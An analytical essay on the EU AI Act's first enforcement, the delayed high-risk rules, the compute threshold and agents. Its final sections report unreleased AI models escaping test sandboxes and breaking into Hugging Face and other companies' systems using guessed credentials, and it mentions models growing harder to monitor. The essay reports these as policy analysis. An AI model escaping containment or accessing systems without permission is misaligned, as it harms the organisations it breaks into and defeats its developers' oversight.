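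The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It picked developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored its informal questions. Euractiv had reported earlier that many developers published very little or nothing about their data. A year after the duty began, many companies were neglecting one of the simplest requirements in the chapter, so the first year of friendly supervision had not been enough to make them comply.

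A company that does not answer gets a second request, and after that the Commission can fine it for not responding. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cases in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a German news agency report. It later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether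 the Act covers incidents during testing, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted when the requests became known.

The Commission has not yet fined OpenAI or Anthropic or opened a formal case against either. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and might open them in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that a Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

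Four months is a short time by EU standards. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal case that December, against X, and imposed its first fine two years later. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, enforcement of the model rules will be moving at about the same pace.

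Staff numbers may slow enforcement. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Virkkunen had earlier told the Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The compliance team has about one person for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and the Digital Omnibus directs it to give the AI Office enough permanent experts.

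The AI Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Businesses that build on a model can report its provider for breaking the model rules, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These channels matter because the office gets most of its information about a model from the company that made it.

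Brando Benifei, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. But Commission officials told Foo (2026) of Reuters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before going public. If the officials are right, the reporting duty worked before anyone could be fined for ignoring it.

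### Did the code only postpone the difficult part?

Critics can argue that the chapter looks durable only because the legislators left its hard questions open. In December 2023 the legislators agreed that developers must reduce systemic risk, but not on what that meant in practice. In the spring of 2025, companies still could not get a firm answer about what they would have to do by August. The code appeared about three weeks before the duties began, and the guidelines two weeks before.

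Leaving the substance to a code also moved political choices out of the legislature. In March 2025 Benifei and several others who had negotiated the Act protested that the code's latest draft made it optional to assess some risks, such as discrimination and harm to democracy. They thought this rewrote a law the Parliament had already voted on. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to conclude that a given one is not systemic.

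Some of the code is still hard to interpret. In October 2026, 15 months after the code came out, the European Commission published a legal study of Commitment 8, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study concentrates on the measure that divides up the four responsibilities, because that measure most needs clarification. It ends with a checklist and advice on what companies should do first.

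Companies also cannot turn to harmonised standards for more certainty. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check, for example, how much compute a company really used.

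The defence is that a detailed chapter would have aged much faster. In September 2024, nine months after the deal, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more compute on each question. The drafters of the code were just starting work, so they could take such models into account. If the negotiators had written tests and thresholds into the Act in December 2023, changing them would have required a new law agreed by both the Parliament and the Council. The arrangement also fits Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, since the AI Office can revise a code without going back to the legislature.

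I find the defence convincing on the whole, but incomplete. The high-risk rules also left their detail to later documents, and the EU had to postpone those rules when the documents failed to arrive. Deferring the detail worked for the model rules because one public body was responsible for finishing the job, and the job was fairly small. The AI Office controlled the timetable because it organised the drafting itself, and the Commission could have imposed common rules if the code had failed. The Office also had to deal with only a few dozen companies, most of which had been testing their models and publishing safety policies before the Act required it.

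It is also unsettled what the Act itself requires. A fined company can go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel the fine or change its amount. Since the code has limited legal effect, the judges would have to decide what Article 55 requires companies to do to assess and mitigate systemic risk, relying largely on the few sentences that negotiators agreed in December 2023.

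## Did the older, slower part of the EU AI Act last better?

The rules for high-risk systems are the natural comparison for the model chapter because the same legislators adopted both in the same law. The high-risk rules had years more preparation, yet they have the worse record so far. Shortly before most of them were due to apply, the EU passed a law that postponed them and narrowed some of them. However, the delay was mainly caused by factors outside the text of the rules, and no company has yet had to comply with any high-risk duty.

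### Six years of preparation

*AI Act implementation timeline* (Marcelin and Killmayer, 2025) traces the Act back to a 2018 Commission communication. That June the Commission appointed a group of 52 outside experts. In April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and sound handling of data. The guidelines were voluntary, and several hundred organisations tried out the checklist that came with them.

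In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper, a document that sets out policy ideas for comment. It proposed making requirements of this kind binding, but only for high-risk AI. A system would normally count as high-risk if a company used it in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way likely to cause serious harm. More than 1,200 people and organisations responded. In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission replaced this two-part test with a list of specific uses and a link to existing product law.

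The 2021 proposal had a full impact assessment, which the model chapter never had. The assessment compared several options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for all AI, and settled on binding rules for high-risk systems with voluntary codes for the rest. It estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. The Commission's internal quality board rejected the first version in December 2020 and cleared a revised one in March 2021.

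Parliament and Council changed a good deal over the next 39 months, but the main requirements in the final Act are recognisably those the Commission proposed in 2021.

### What a company has to do

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing, border control and the courts. Annex I lists EU product laws, for example on medical devices, lifts and toys. AI is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check the product before sale.

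Under the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must look for risks throughout the product's life and reduce them, and check its training data for gaps and bias. It must write technical documentation and build the software to keep logs. It must give the employer usable instructions, and a person there must be able to supervise and overrule the software. The software must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named responsibilities for meeting these requirements, and it must register the product in an EU database.

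A provider can usually certify its own compliance. Among the listed uses, only some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an outside assessor. A provider can also declare that a product in a listed field is not high-risk if it does only a minor or preparatory task. The provider must document that judgement and still register the product.

Almost all of these duties contain a word like "appropriate" or "sufficient". The Act does not specify how accurate a CV-ranking tool must be, or which test for bias is good enough, because the legislators expected technical standards to do so.

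### Why the rules were not ready

In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission described how harmonised standards are made. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, then reviews the result. If the review is positive, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Only then is a company that follows the standard presumed to comply.

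The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, a month before the Parliament adopted its position on the Act. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies, began drafting them while the Act's wording was still changing. They missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025, which fell nine and thirteen months after the final text appeared.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal in October. The standard took 38 months from request to adoption, about as long as the whole Act took from proposal to publication.

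CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) oversells the standard by claiming that it "changes everything". The standard covers the quality management system, so it sets out how a company should organise its compliance work, but not how a seller of hiring software should test for bias. The European Parliamentary Research Service reported in October that the other standards were still in development.

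National governments were late as well. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least one authority to police the market and one to approve the outside assessors, known as notified bodies. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of their contact points. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally.

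Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act for the Parliament, thinks governments deserve more of the blame than the standards bodies. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), she points out that standards are voluntary and a company can prove compliance in other ways, but the Act cannot work without national authorities. Her point about standards holds for most companies, though not quite all. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use that option only if standards, or substitutes that the Commission adopts, also cover all of the AI Act's requirements. Without them, it must find and pay a notified body for an assessment it might otherwise avoid.

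The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that officials said they needed more time to work through comments. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, eleven weeks before the duties for listed uses were due to start.

### A quick law to delay a slow one

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started after the Commission declared that standards and other support were ready. Companies would then have had six months to comply for listed uses and a year for products. Without that declaration, the duties would have started in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

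Caroli saw a bad incentive in tying the application date to the standards, because companies help write them and a company that wanted the later date would try to slow them down. In March 2026 the Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that its press notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, summed up as "clear application dates". The final law has fixed dates that do not depend on the standards.

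Caroli had also warned that the Commission was taking a risk by putting the delay into a package with more contentious changes. A separate one-article amendment could have passed in a couple of months. If the package stalled, the original duties would apply on 2 August 2026 and then perhaps stop again. That nearly happened. Negotiators reached a provisional deal only on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. The act bears the date 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. (One briefing from the Parliament's research service dates the adoption to 29 May, but the act itself records the June votes.)

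The legislators attributed the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready on time, which they wrote had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Neither reason concerns the content of the high-risk duties.

The Omnibus took under eight months from proposal to signature, less than half the average for a first-reading law. It had no impact assessment of its own. The Commission argued that the changes were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested", and offered a staff paper that estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. Caroli replied that several of the "technical" changes reopened bargains that Parliament and Council had struck with great difficulty. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by several European campaign groups, objected to the weak evidence, thin consultation and rushed timetable.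 So the EU revised its most carefully prepared AI rules with a law that shows several signs of haste. If Brenner and Fazekas' findings on missing impact assessments also apply to EU law, the Omnibus is itself a good candidate for early amendment.

### Which changes were only about dates?

| Provision | 2024 Act | After the Omnibus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed uses | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Date |
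| Duties for AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2027 | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Date |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Same date, but 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Date |
| Meaning of "safety component" | Any part with a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property | Leaves out parts that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure is dangerous | Substance |
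| AI literacy of staff | Companies must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development | Substance |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | Machinery law will contain the duties | Substance |
| Register of systems that providers consider not high-risk | Full entry | Shorter entry | Substance |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Substance |

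Postponing the high-risk duties also changes which systems they cover, so date and substance are harder to separate than the table suggests. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until the provider significantly changes their design. (Systems for public authorities are an exception, and the 2024 Act gave them until August 2030 to comply.) The Omnibus explains that once a company has lawfully sold a single copy before the cut-off, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the duties. The sixteen-month delay therefore lets more hiring and credit software onto the market that may never have to comply. The exemption may not last long for software that companies update constantly, but the Omnibus does not define a "significant change" any further.

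The new definition of a safety component corrects a flaw in the older, slower part of the Act. The 2021 proposal used the term "safety function" without explaining it, and in 2026 the legislators accepted that providers could not tell from the definition whether their products were covered. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so the new definition is only modestly narrower.

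The Parliament added the literacy duty in 2023, alongside its rules for foundation models, so it was not part of the slower half of the Act. It has applied since February 2025 and is one of the few duties in the Act that the EU weakened after they had taken effect. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty from companies and leave governments to encourage literacy. The legislators kept a weaker version, which does not require a company to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level of literacy.

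Machinery makers won the largest substantive change to the high-risk rules. The Omnibus moved the EU's machinery law to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by delegated act, to apply by 2 August 2028. Duties for other regulated products start on the same date, so on paper the change adds no delay for machinery. But nobody yet knows what the delegated act will contain.

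In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, describe an imagined forklift that brakes by itself when its AI detects a person. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, and it leaves no record showing why. Until the delegated act arrives, they argue, manufacturers may choose to follow the AI Act's standards, but a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. Emergency braking plainly counts as a "safety component" under the current definition, since its purpose is to prevent injury, but they fear that an even narrower definition could exclude it.

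The Omnibus allows a similar but more limited change for other regulated products. If a product law already protects people at least as well as a given AI Act duty, the Commission can limit that duty, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the details by August 2027.

Campaigners did stop the Commission's proposal to delete the registration requirement for providers who decide that their own product is not high-risk. The final law keeps the requirement, with less information in each entry. AlgorithmWatch welcomed that outcome but thinks the shorter entries will make it harder for outsiders to check whether providers classify their products honestly.

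### The gap that the slow list left

The ban on sexual images adds to the Act's list of prohibited practices, which dates from the 2021 proposal. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, which users had used to undress people in photographs.

Under the ban, a provider may not sell a system made for producing such images. It also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of it and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using a system to produce such images. The same rules apply to material showing child sexual abuse.

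AI-generated fake nudes are the clearest case in which years of deliberation produced a rule that did not fit. DeepNude, an app that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, caused an outcry in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. The 2024 Act required people to label deepfakes but did not ban this use. On 22 May 2026, in its first yearly review of the list of banned practices, the Commission identified a possible gap, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Parliament and Council had already agreed to close it. The ban became law within a few months of Parliament's March vote and took effect on 2 December 2026, so it is far too early to judge whether the quick rule works better.

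The same review found no immediate need to change the list of high-risk uses. This is only weak evidence that the slowly written list still fits, because nobody had yet applied the duties the Commission was reviewing.

### Did the Omnibus fix anything?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the delay mostly gave the EU more time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), she argues that the Act's faults lie in its design. The standards are supposed to work across healthcare, policing and education, but a standard that suits one field may be close to meaningless in another. Companies whose products fall under several EU laws need assessors with expertise in all of them, and few such assessors exist. She writes that a provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard did not exist may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. She does praise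 the ban on sexual images, because there the legislators found a specific problem and fixed it.

In the Parliament's announcement of the vote, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the Omnibus through the Parliament, described it as "preserving the AI Act's architecture", and the other, Arba Kokalari, said they were "pressing the pause button". The Future of Privacy Forum agrees with McNamara that the Act's core obligations and philosophy are intact.

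Both views can be true, since a law can keep its structure along with its faults. But the Omnibus did more about those faults than Raposo allows. It lets an assessor apply once for approval under both the AI Act and a product law, and it tells the Commission to request standards that satisfy both. Her point about standards that span very different fields is harder to answer, and a delay doesn't address it. If the remaining standards are too vague to help a hospital or a police force, the problem will still exist in December 2027 even if they all arrive on time.

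### Is slowness to blame?

The hurried chapter on general-purpose AI models took effect on schedule with its duties unchanged, while the more slowly drafted high-risk rules were delayed and somewhat weakened. This does not necessarily mean that slow drafting made the high-risk rules age worse.

The Act's original prohibitions are a good check on that conclusion. They come from the same 2021 proposal as the high-risk duties, and the same people negotiated both over the same 39 months. But a ban on scoring citizens for their social behaviour needs no technical standard or notified body, and the prohibitions began to apply on schedule in February 2025. The difference in timing is much more likely to come from what each set of rules needed before anyone could apply it than from the speed of drafting.

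The high-risk rules were the most demanding part of the Act in that they depended on two standards bodies, the governments of 27 countries, a supply of qualified assessors and a fit with a long list of product laws. The model chapter depended mainly on the Commission. If legislators had written the high-risk duties in six months, those duties would still have depended on the same things, and the wait would probably have been just as long.

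The slow drafters still bear some of the blame, because they chose to rely on standards and set an unrealistic timetable despite three years of preparation and an impact assessment. EU product law has relied on harmonised standards since the 1980s, so the Commission could have known that they are often late. These standards also had less to build on than usual. Engineers had long agreed on how to test a lift cable, but there was no settled method for testing whether a person can meaningfully overrule an algorithm.

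The larger difficulty is that the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so the main test has not taken place. Their survival shows only that the Parliament and the Council still want them. Nobody has used them to stop a biased hiring tool, and no court has had to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means for a credit score.

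## Do the EU's model rules fit the AI systems of 2026?

Unlike the high-risk rules, the chapter on general-purpose models already applies, and regulators have to use it on models far more capable than any that existed when it was negotiated. Its broad definition still covers the strongest models on sale, but its details have aged faster. The compute threshold that triggers the strictest duties is out of date, and the chapter deals only partly with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Lawyers also disagree about whether it covers models that a company has not released. This question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models from several companies got out of tests and into other organisations' computers.

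### How to estimate training compute

Many developers do not publish how much compute they used to train a model, but anyone who knows a language model's size and how much text it learned from can estimate whether it passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

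OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. GPT-3 would therefore count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's 10^23 guideline, but it used only about a thirtieth of the 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the month the Act was published. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold.

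| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

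DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but activates about 37 billion of them for each token, so only those are used in the formula. DeepSeek reported that the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most standard tests, with less than a tenth of the compute.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the hours its chips ran by their speed. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which at full speed would be about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Chips in large training runs usually reach about a third of their top speed, so this method gives roughly the same answer as the formula.

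Neither calculation settles every case, because the Act's preamble counts all the computation that improves a model before release, including generating artificial training data and fine-tuning. This gives a company near the threshold some room to argue. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) warn that companies may put effort into gaming the number, and that both companies and regulators will study the number instead of the risk. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support from Amazon and Microsoft, both of which have a commercial interest in the rules.

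### How many models exceed the threshold?

When negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, only a handful of models exceeded it, including OpenAI's GPT-4. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30. It reviewed the releases of seven companies with enough hardware for such large training runs, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. For lesser-known developers, it searched public test results for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model it knew to be above the threshold.

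That count covers only models that companies have announced and is certainly too low by now. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would be above it by the end of 2028.

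The growing number matters because the Act defines systemic risk as coming from capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. In 2023 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced in the world. Today such a model may be years behind, but its developer still has to notify the Commission and meet the extra duties unless it can rebut the presumption, which is meant to happen only exceptionally. Kumar and Manning found that a moving threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would add a much steadier number of models, about 14 to 16 a year.

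### Why compute has become a weaker guide

The extra duties should probably also cover some models that fall below the threshold. Until about 2024, developers mostly improved their models by training larger ones on more text, so compute and capability rose together. They have since found several ways to improve a model without a much larger training run.

One is reinforcement learning. After the main training run, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. This compute counts under the Act, but a small amount can improve a model a lot. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by training V3 further in this way. The company put the cost of that step at $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of V3's main training run. R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on many mathematics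 and coding tests, and its total compute was well below 10^25.

Developers can also let a model work longer on each question. This extra computation happens when people use the model, so it does not count as training, and the same model can be fairly ordinary or very strong depending on how much computation its operator uses per question. This kind of use is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts capacity for running AI agents as having grown 4.6 times in the year before November 2026, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity as a whole.

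The last technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and can come close to its performance at a fraction of the cost. Meyers and colleagues point out that the small model probably inherits the large one's risks, even if its own compute is far below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating a distilled version as the same model, but only if the original developer, or someone acting for it, does the distilling. The rule does not cover distillation by a competitor.

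The threshold still has a reasonable defence. The figure is available early, outsiders can check it, and developers have not given up on scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argued that the race to build very large models was not over, although many people were disappointed by OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and took it as proof that bigger training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. The leading companies' strongest models of 2026 are almost certainly all far above 10^25. The threshold therefore covers the models that most worry regulators, and its errors mostly concern which less advanced models it includes.

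Meyers and his co-authors suggest the number of users as a simpler measure that does not depend on technology and is harder to game. A serious weakness is that it would have ranked Anthropic's Mythos, one of the year's most dangerous models, as unimportant, because few people could use it after its restricted release. A model that a company uses only internally would score close to zero. The Act already treats reach as one criterion among several, which seems better than relying on it alone.

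France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code of practice, was among the experts who supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. A higher threshold would no longer cover older, weaker models, but it would still miss distilled models and those trained heavily with reinforcement learning that already fall below the current one, and it would miss more of them. Changing the threshold in either direction would reduce one of these errors and increase the other. A good revision would have to add tests of what a model can do, which the Act also allows.

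### Agents and the chain of responsibility

A chatbot replies to a person, who then decides what to do, while an AI agent acts on its own. It runs programs, visits websites and sends messages, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The Act never mentions AI agents, but parts of it apply to them.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model does not depend on how people use the model, so a model that drives an agent is still covered. The European Commission confirmed this reading in August 2026, when it listed agents among the tools that companies build on these models. The criteria for labelling a model as a systemic risk include its level of autonomy and the tools it can access. The preamble also mentions models that can control physical systems or copy themselves. The negotiators who agreed on this text in 2023 had clearly considered AI systems that take actions.

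But the chapter regulates the model, while much of the danger in an agent depends on later decisions, such as whether to connect the model to an email account or a payment system and which actions need a person's approval. Meyers and his co-authors argue that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories well. An agent that can do almost anything has no single intended purpose that would put it on the high-risk list, and the duties for general-purpose models fall on a company that may have had no part in building the agent.

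They trace the problem to the Act's linear picture of the AI industry, in which one company makes a model, another builds a system on it, and a third, the deployer, uses the system. But one product may switch between several developers' models, and some models learn from the outputs of others. Many businesses also get their models through a large platform such as Microsoft's, which offered more than 1,700 in 2025, and the Act gives such platforms hardly any role.

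Suppose a small firm sells an agent that runs online shops. The agent uses three models from different developers, which the firm rents through a cloud platform, and it deletes a shop's customer records by mistake. Running a shop is not on the high-risk list, so the firm does not have the duty to report serious incidents that providers of high-risk systems have. If one of the models is above the systemic-risk threshold, its developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but nobody has to tell the developer that this one happened. If the developer finds out, the Act does not require it to warn other firms that use the same model. Developers below the threshold have no duty to monitor their models after release. EU product law still imposes a general duty to tell the authorities about a product that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, but lost records might not qualify.

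Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls this a regulatory blind spot and connects it to the chapter's late addition. Systemic risk comes from a model but causes harm through a system, which may escape close supervision unless it falls into a high-risk category. Carey also objects that the Act sorts models into only two groups, with and without systemic risk, and largely leaves companies to judge what the risks are.

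The criticism is right about the structure, but the role of haste can easily be overstated. The Commission's slower 2021 proposal was built only around systems and their intended purposes, and it would have dealt with a general agent even worse. The late chapter at least gave regulators someone to question. The gap also matters less when one corporate group makes both the model and the agent, because the AI Office then supervises both. The companies whose agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026 had also developed the underlying models. The gap is widest for agents that independent firms build on other companies' models, particularly smaller or freely downloadable ones.

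Meyers and his co-authors would replace the fixed roles with general duties to cooperate. Everyone involved in a product would have to share the information others need to prevent or resolve an incident, and the industry would build a common system for reporting incidents. One company would still be responsible before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicate checks. That division is sensible, but a duty that falls on everyone is hard to enforce, and it would need detailed guidance, which the EU has repeatedly delivered late.

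### Models that escaped from tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox, a closed testing environment, without human direction. They then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. It explained in a September assessment that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

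Google followed on 18 September. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, using information it found online and login details it guessed. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, OpenAI's models had also been involved in a hacking incident at a German website.

These cases differ in how much the developer was at fault, but they raise the same legal difficulty. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models until someone places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data about how it performs. That description was written for planned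 trials, such as trying out a camera system in a railway station, and doesn't easily fit a model that breaks out of a closed test.

The exemption is older than the model chapter. The Council's December 2022 position already left out research and development on AI systems, for the sensible reason that a university or company should not have to prepare conformity papers for something that may never leave the laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market. Product law works that way because an unsold product rarely hurts outsiders, but an unreleased model with an internet connection can break into a stranger's computer.

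### Does the Act cover them?

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU's AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also thought it a stretch to say that somebody had put an escaped agent into service. The Act's wording gives him good support. It defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and placing it on the market means supplying it in the course of business. OpenAI did not supply its test models to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense.

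The Commission takes a broader view. An anonymous official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately.

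Several provisions of the chapter help the Commission, because they would make little sense if nothing before a model's release mattered. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Meyers and his co-authors describe the reporting duty as covering serious incidents caused by a model's development or use. A company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which it may learn before training ends.

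They do not settle the question, however, because each of them falls on a provider. If a company later sells the model that escaped, a court could fairly easily decide that the company's duties reached back to the testing phase. A model that the company never intends to sell is a harder case, and it is the actual one. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

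Under the Act's preamble, a developer's duties should not apply to a model that it uses only for internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A research model that never does anything outside the laboratory is therefore exempt. But AI companies increasingly use their own best models to write the code for their products and to develop the next models. One could argue that this work is essential to what they sell, and that breaking into a company affects the rights of anyone whose data it holds. Neither argument is certain to win, because a preamble helps judges to interpret a law but cannot create a duty on its own.

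*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) set out the arguments on both sides months before the incidents. Pistillo, writing for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found four ways to read the Act as covering models that a company uses only internally. All four start from the provisions on whom the Act applies to, one of which covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems. He also considered the likely objections to these readings, paying particular attention to another exemption, for systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. Andrš thinks the question will become more pressing if AI systems begin to create their successors without human help, since much of that work would happen inside companies.

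The Commission's statements are not quite consistent. It told Soares that the duties for advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which includes testing, but the anonymous official ruled out enforcement during testing. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the Act required about an incident in May, when models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library, which implies that the Act applies to escapes. It has said that OpenAI did inform it about the Hugging Face attack. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office, in its first requests, asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

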